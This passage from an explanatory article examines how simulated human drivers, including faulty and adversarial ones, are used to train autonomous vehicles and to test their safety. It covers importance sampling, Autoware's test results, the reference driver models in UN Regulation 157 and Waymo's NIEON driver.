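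They argue against relying on estimates of what each driver is like, because two vehicles that meet at a junction may interact too briefly to make them. Their vehicles instead learn from exposure to many kinds of driver, and a separate check removes high-risk actions. A follow-up chapter, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), concludes that coordination matters more as the surrounding traffic gets more aggressive. The scenarios favour that conclusion to some extent, since the researchers designed them so that a car could merge or exit only if several autonomous vehicles cooperated. One might slow down to hold back aggressive drivers while others sped up to open a gap, a tactic that a lone robotaxi could not use.

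### Practising for emergencies

Training can also concentrate on the seconds after somebody else's mistake. Dong, Chen and Labi (2021), in *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors*, built a system for this in CARLA. The vehicle first drives at random to collect data, and small neural networks learn to predict where it and each nearby car will be a moment later. At every step it then does the following:

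1. It generates many random sequences of actions.
2. It uses the networks to predict where each sequence would lead.
3. It adds up the danger along the way. Each car on a collision course within a set time contributes 1 divided by the seconds to impact, so a crash two seconds away counts for 0.5 and one four seconds away for 0.25. Roadside objects count in a similar way.
4. It carries out the first action of the least dangerous sequence and starts again.

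The system avoided more than 85% of collisions in the staged emergencies, but that figure depends heavily on how the researchers staged them, because some errors make a collision unavoidable. The danger score also has no term for progress, so the plan with the lowest score is always to stay away from everyone. That suits a system that takes over in an emergency, but a vehicle that drove this way all the time would never merge.

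### Drivers who cause trouble on purpose

Random faults mostly happen at harmless moments. In adversarial training, a program instead controls some of the background drivers and searches for behaviour that makes the autonomous vehicle's current policy fail. The policy then trains on those cases, and in the closed-loop version the program repeats the search against the improved policy.

The easiest way to make a vehicle fail is to ram it, and that teaches almost nothing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the advantage of each action,

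A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the average over the actions the policy might take. If a car swerves into the vehicle from a metre away, every action leads to the same crash, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. GigaFlow's filter would discard such a moment. Its speed-related penalty does give the policy a reason to brake before a crash it cannot prevent, since hitting something at 10 m/s costs 1 point less than hitting it at 20.

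Training with impossible drivers can still make a policy too cautious. The vehicle would have been safe if it had kept well away from the other car a few seconds before the ramming. If nothing distinguished that car from the rest, the policy learns to keep well away from all cars.

Asymmetric self-play tries to avoid this with two policies, a teacher and a student. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the teacher learns to create challenging but solvable scenarios for the student. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* reports that this significantly reduced collisions in ordinary scenes and in unusual ones held back from training, while the traffic remained as realistic on other measures. The trained drivers could also create hard scenes for policies they had not encountered in training. The researchers could therefore train them efficiently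 in a simple simulator, then use them to test and train a complete driving system with simulated sensors.

The retries in Wei and colleagues' CounterPlay act as a similar filter, because a scene that no driving style can solve is never used for training.

### What caution costs

Faulty drivers make waiting more attractive, so training with too many of them produces a vehicle that waits too much. In the merge used earlier, where pushing in gains 1 point and a crash loses 1,000, pushing in and waiting are equally good when drivers lapse about once in 1,000 merges. Suppose real drivers lapse once in 2,000 merges but simulated ones lapse once in 200. The policy then learns to wait, and gives up an average of 0.5 points per merge. If the rates are swapped, it learns to push in and loses an average of 4 points per merge.

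In this example, overstating the error rate loses an eighth as much as understating it, and the loss from waiting can never exceed the 1 point that pushing in was worth. This asymmetry is the best argument for training with more faulty drivers than the road contains.

The argument assumes that waiting is safe. If a vehicle stops at the end of a ramp, a driver behind it may not notice. Suppose this happens once in 500 stops, which lowers the average score by 2 points. Pushing in is then the better choice unless drivers on the main road lapse more often than about once in 330 merges. A simulator that makes only the main-road drivers inattentive will not show the danger of stopping. Valiente and colleagues make the related point that over-cautious vehicles are vulnerable to aggressive drivers and can cause congestion and new hazards.

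Congestion makes the problem worse because every gap has a driver behind it who might not be looking, and a policy that rejects one gap for that reason will reject the next one too.

### How many faulty drivers?

GigaFlow's published settings illustrate how the error rate and the crash penalty work together. A vehicle with one goal left earns 1 point for reaching it. Each 0.3-second step multiplies later rewards by 0.999, so arriving ten seconds sooner is worth about 0.033 points. The most crash-averse driver loses 5 points for a collision at 20 m/s. Ignoring any other losses from a crash, this driver gains on average by taking a gap that saves ten seconds if doing so leads to a crash less than about once in 150 times.

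If 5% of the other drivers are faulty, and every lapse during a merge ends in a crash, the faulty drivers would have to be blind in about one merge in eight for the policy to learn to wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write only that the lapses happen "occasionally". If they happen in far fewer than one merge in eight, the faulty drivers can teach the policy to brake or swerve once a lapse begins, but not to wait. Doubling the crash penalty would favour waiting as much as doubling the number of lapses.

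A designer can use this to give the policy more practice with drivers' lapses without making it more cautious. The average loss is the error rate times the penalty, so making lapses ten times as common and cutting the penalty for the crashes they cause to a tenth leaves the best choice unchanged. The policy then encounters ten times as many lapses in the same amount of simulated driving. The lower penalty has to apply only to those crashes, or the policy will become careless about the ones it causes itself. Testers make a similar correction when they oversample rare events.

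None of these researchers trained the same policy with several different shares of faulty drivers and compared the results, so the best share is unknown. The closest experiment comes from car racing. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) randomised either the tyres' grip or all of the car's physical properties, at four strengths including none, and tested each version over 20 laps. Some randomisation made the policy more robust, but too much across all the properties made it perform worse. The same may happen with varied drivers, because a policy that cannot tell which car or driver it faces has to choose one behaviour that works tolerably for all of them.

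Training with faulty drivers might help more if the policy could recognise them. GigaFlow's faulty drivers drive normally until they fail, so the policy can only become more cautious around everyone. A warning sign, such as drifting in the lane, would let the policy tell them apart, but this would help on the road only if distracted people drift in the same way.

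## How does the driver model affect safety tests and approval?

Simulated human drivers have two roles in safety tests. Some drive the traffic around the autonomous vehicle and largely determine how often it faces danger, so errors in modelling them make the measured crash rate wrong. A tester can also put a simulated driver in the autonomous vehicle's place when, for example, another car cuts in, and require the vehicle to do at least as well. This reference driver determines which crashes count against the vehicle, and if it is modelled badly, the test will be too strict or too lenient.

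### Making rare mistakes common

At Michigan's rate of three crashes per million miles, a vehicle as safe as the average human driver would have to drive about 33 million miles to have 100 crashes. Liu and colleagues shorten the test with importance sampling. They make background drivers commit dangerous mistakes far more often than on the road. To correct for this, they count each resulting crash as a small fraction of a crash.

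Suppose a driver on a side road pulls out without noticing the autonomous vehicle one time in 10,000, and half of these mistakes end in a crash. The true rate is 5 crashes per 100,000 encounters. If a tester makes the mistake happen one time in 10 in simulation, 1,000 encounters produce about 100 mistakes and 50 crashes. The mistake is 1,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 0.001 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.05 crashes in 1,000 encounters, which is again 5 per 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters for an equally precise answer.

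For whole drives, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) × P(crash | xᵢ), with W(x) = Π P(u | s) / q(u | s),

where n is the number of test drives and xᵢ is one of them. P(u | s) is the probability that the driver model gives to the background drivers' actions u in situation s, and q(u | s) is their probability in the modified test. The weight W multiplies these ratios over every time step, so a crash that took two boosted mistakes would count as a millionth. In the example, an encounter without a mistake has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. If the vehicle crashes while everyone else is behaving normally, that counts as slightly more than one crash.

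The tester also has to choose which mistakes to boost. At each moment, the program gives every nearby driver a criticality score by multiplying the probability of each possible action by the chance that it leads to a crash, then adding the products. A driver with a 1 in 10,000 chance of pulling out, which would cause a crash half the time, scores 0.00005. A driver ahead with a 1 in 100 chance of braking sharply, which would cause a crash one time in 1,000, scores 0.00001. The program boosts the dangerous actions of the highest-scoring driver and lets the others drive normally.

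### What the weights cannot correct

Importance sampling is unbiased, so its average result over many repetitions equals the result of unlimited driving among the same simulated drivers. It does not make those drivers realistic. If real drivers pull out without looking one time in 5,000, the estimate in the example is half the true rate.

If a driver model makes a mistake half as often as real drivers do, the tester can fairly easily correct the crash rate by doubling the weight of every crash that followed the mistake, without running another simulation. Reweighting cannot correct for behaviour that the model gives a probability of zero, because that behaviour never occurs in the test. The Michigan simulation, for example, models errors only as neglect, so it leaves out drivers who see the vehicle but misjudge its speed.

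The criticality scores rely on a driver model too, because Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash from how a human driver would cope. A vehicle with weaknesses that people don't have will crash at moments the program has not made more frequent. The estimate stays unbiased, but such crashes turn up only as often as in ordinary traffic, and each counts as roughly a whole crash, so one or two can change the result greatly.

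### Autoware's results

Liu and colleagues published results in October 2026 from two tests of Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. They gave it the true positions of surrounding road users, so the simulations tested its decisions and not its sensors.

The first test, which resembles a driving exam, covered 14 skills in 783 test cases. Each case was run three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to determine the difficulty of the cases. For cut-ins, they calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each test case and compared that with 11,701 recorded examples. They classed a case as high-risk if fewer than 1% of people had braked that hard, and left it out as infeasible if nobody had.

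Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It failed these eight:

| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian or cyclist crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming car in its lane | 71% |
| Responding to a car turning left | 56% |
| Responding to a car merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
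| Responding to a car turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

The test deliberately includes many hard cases, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often Autoware would crash on a road. Autoware passed the cut-in test despite overreacting in 81% of the runs. The test involves only Autoware's vehicle and the car cutting in, so there is no car behind to hit Autoware when it brakes too hard.

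The second test used importance sampling to estimate Autoware's crash rate from about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity test track among Michigan's background drivers. The estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million. Ordinary simulation would have been enough to show that Autoware was unsafe, because it would crash about once every 330 miles. Importance sampling becomes necessary for vehicles that are nearly as safe as people, and the driver model also matters most for these vehicles.

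Some of Autoware's crashes happened because it did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, and reacted only once the other car was in its path. The number of such crashes depends on how often the simulated drivers force their way in. If they do so twice as often as real drivers, and every crash happened this way, Autoware's true rate would be 1.5 per thousand miles, still 500 times the human rate of about 3 per million. The same error would matter much more for a vehicle with an estimated rate of 4 per million miles. Its true rate would be 2 per million, so it would be judged more dangerous than human drivers when it was safer. Errors of this size are plausible, since swapping the background drivers in BehaviorBench changed one policy's collision rate by a factor of seven or more.

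Autoware's crash count also includes impacts below 5 mph, many of which people would not report to the police. This probably exaggerates the difference from human drivers, but by far less than a factor of 1,000.

Some faults the simulation exposed do not depend on drivers making mistakes. Autoware once froze in a roundabout after replanning its path around a car that had edged in. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

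Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real cars. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed all ten of its test cases, in which low robotic platforms carried a dummy car or a dummy child into its path. In a second test, they ran Autoware in a real car on the track, surrounded by simulated traffic. When one simulated driver ran a red light, the car braked but still hit the virtual vehicle.

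### The reference drivers in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway and do all the driving until they ask the person to take over. The car has to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. An annex includes models of such a driver to help decide which crashes the driver could have avoided. If the model avoids a crash in a given situation, the crash is preventable and the automated car should avoid it too. If the model crashes, the car only has to reduce the severity.

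The first model originated with Japan's car manufacturers. In a cut-in, its driver does the following:

1. She ignores the other car until it has moved more than 0.375 m sideways from the centre of its lane.
2. She takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. She brakes only if she would reach the other car within two seconds at the current closing speed.
4. Her braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

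Suppose she is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s moves in front of her. She gets 11.5 m closer during her 1.15-second delay, and another 9.5 m closer while braking to match the other car's speed. The crash is therefore preventable only if the gap is at least 21 m when the other car leaves the centre of its lane. An automated car that braked equally hard but started after only 0.2 seconds would need 11.5 m, so the standard is fairly easy to meet for a machine that detects the cut-in promptly.

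### A driver who brakes early

The regulation's original models assumed that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, argued that these models leave out defensive driving. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas and colleagues proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, in which a driver slows gently before a situation becomes an emergency.

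"Fuzzy" means that the model grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of judging a situation either safe or unsafe. It first checks whether the other car's sideways and forward movement could bring it into the driver's path. If so, it calculates one grade that rises as the driver leaves too little room to be careful, and a second that rises as a crash becomes imminent. While the second grade is zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the first grade, so a grade of 0.5 produces gentle braking at 2 m/s². Once the second grade is above zero, the driver can brake at up to 6 m/s².

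Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation, which lets a driver brake early, greatly reduces the number of unpreventable situations. In the example above, two seconds of gentle braking at 2 m/s² before the cut-in would reduce the closing speed from 10 to 6 m/s and leave the driver 4 m further back. With the first model's delay and hard braking, she would then need a gap of 11 m instead of 21 m. When they compared four models on real traffic data, their fuzzy model best distinguished preventable situations from unpreventable ones. The regulation now contains both the fuzzy model and the model with a fixed delay, so whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on which one a manufacturer or authority uses.

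### Testing the reference drivers on real near-crashes

The comparison by Mattas and colleagues used recordings of everyday motorway driving, which contain few emergencies. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on dangerous cut-ins from SHRP2, a study that filmed volunteers driving their own cars. They narrowed 685 recorded events to 38 near-crashes by excluding, for example, drivers who were distracted, swerved instead of braking, or were in very slow traffic.

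For each event, the researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from the video. They removed the real driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when the car would brake. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Real drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start of braking, compared with the real driver | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
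| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It crashed in three of the 24 events where someone had to react, or 13%, but with so few events the true share could be from about 3% to 32%. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly.

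This happens because the modelled driver always starts braking 1.15 seconds after noticing a car moving across, whereas real drivers can react sooner when it moves quickly. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide, in a lane 3.5 m wide, and its side is about 0.5 m from the lane marking when the modelled driver notices it. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it is only 0.1 m over the line when braking starts. If it swerves across at 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.25 m over.

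The fuzzy model had the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver did, and in one of them it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that drivers constantly drift a little within their lanes, and that a competent driver doesn't brake for every such movement.

If the reference driver in an approval test reacts too late, an automated car can pass despite crashes that ordinary people would avoid. If the reference driver reacts too early, the test treats some crashes as preventable that no person could have prevented. Mattas and colleagues see this higher standard as an advantage of their model. But if a manufacturer meets it by making the car brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly, the car will annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. A car could instead meet the standard by detecting cut-ins quickly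 and braking hard.

The 38 drivers were an imperfect comparison group, since two-thirds were under 35 and all of them drove in the US, whereas the regulation applies in Europe. SHRP2 usually detected near-crashes by looking for sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, so drivers who noticed the danger early and eased off are probably missing. Olleja and colleagues therefore think their sample drives no more safely than average. If so, a competent and careful model should have reacted earlier than most of these drivers, which makes the fixed-delay model's late braking look worse. The fuzzy model's early braking is harder to judge, because some of it may be what a careful driver would do.

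They conclude that both models need substantial improvement before they belong in a regulation. They suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing models against near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday driving. They also recommend considering Waymo's reference driver, which bases its response time on how the situation develops.

### Waymo's attentive driver

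Waymo tests its software against a simulated driver it calls NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or distracted and is always looking towards the danger. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON's braking resembles the Japanese model's, building up steadily to a maximum, but that NIEON can also steer away.

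The main difference is in when it responds. Waymo's researchers fitted response times to real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response time is a linear function of the ramp-up time, roughly the time a situation takes to change from looking normal to being clearly dangerous:

response time = α + β × ramp-up time.

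With made-up values of α = 0.4 seconds and β = 0.8, a driver responds in 0.8 seconds to a sudden swerve that becomes obvious in 0.5 seconds, and in 2 seconds to a slow drift that becomes obvious in 2 seconds. As in the active-inference model described earlier, the driver responds to surprise.

Waymo can make the test stricter by reducing α, which is like comparing its cars with drivers who react faster. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, reducing α by 0.2 seconds gives the reference driver another 2 m to stop. Waymo says it chooses α based on the level of risk it considers acceptable and combines the test result with other safety criteria. But Waymo sets the value for its own test, so outsiders would need to know α to judge how strict the test was.

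Tests against a reference driver also don't measure how the vehicle got into danger, because they begin when the conflict is under way. Suppose vehicle A gets into ten conflicts per million miles and crashes in 10% of them, while vehicle B gets into two and crashes in 30%. A does better against a reference driver, but it crashes once per million miles, compared with 0.6 times for B. A simulation with background drivers would count the conflicts correctly if those drivers create them as often as real ones do.

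*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing reference drivers for following fixed rules and handling only one to three interacting road users. It proposes learning a reference driver from a large set of recorded human driving. A learned driver might work well for busy junctions, but it would need the same checks against near-crashes as the regulation's models.

### What the new UN rules require

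The UN has since drafted a broader regulation, number 185, for automated driving systems in general. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Regulation 157 still applies to lane-keeping systems.

The new regulation keeps the competent and careful human driver as its standard, but only as a "general concept". According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after launch.

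The accompanying guidance leaves the choice of benchmark to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed revision under which they would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, taking national differences into account. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess it against a list of behaviours, or combine the two, and neither approach is presumed to be better. A manufacturer could presumably still use a model like those in Regulation 157, but would have to justify it.

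This avoids writing another flawed equation into law, but it makes approvals harder to compare, because two manufacturers can meet the same standard using reference drivers of different strictness. When NHTSA asked for comments on the UN's parallel global rules, Consumer Reports (2026) similarly objected that comparison with a hypothetical human is not enough without objective criteria, and asked for independent checks of manufacturers' safety arguments.

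*Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles by Britain's Department for Transport, proposes judging vehicles by ten behaviours, such as predicting hazards and behaving predictably. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because trials in Britain will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

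Driver models still matter under the British proposals. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the draft principles call for data from similar places and circumstances that represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers. A reference driver model fitted to American recordings would probably not qualify without further evidence. Simulated tests would also need background drivers who are distracted or break the law, because they include many of the drivers most likely to hit the vehicle.

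UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer that relies on simulated traffic may therefore have to show an approval authority that its simulated drivers behave enough like real ones, including in the mistakes they make.
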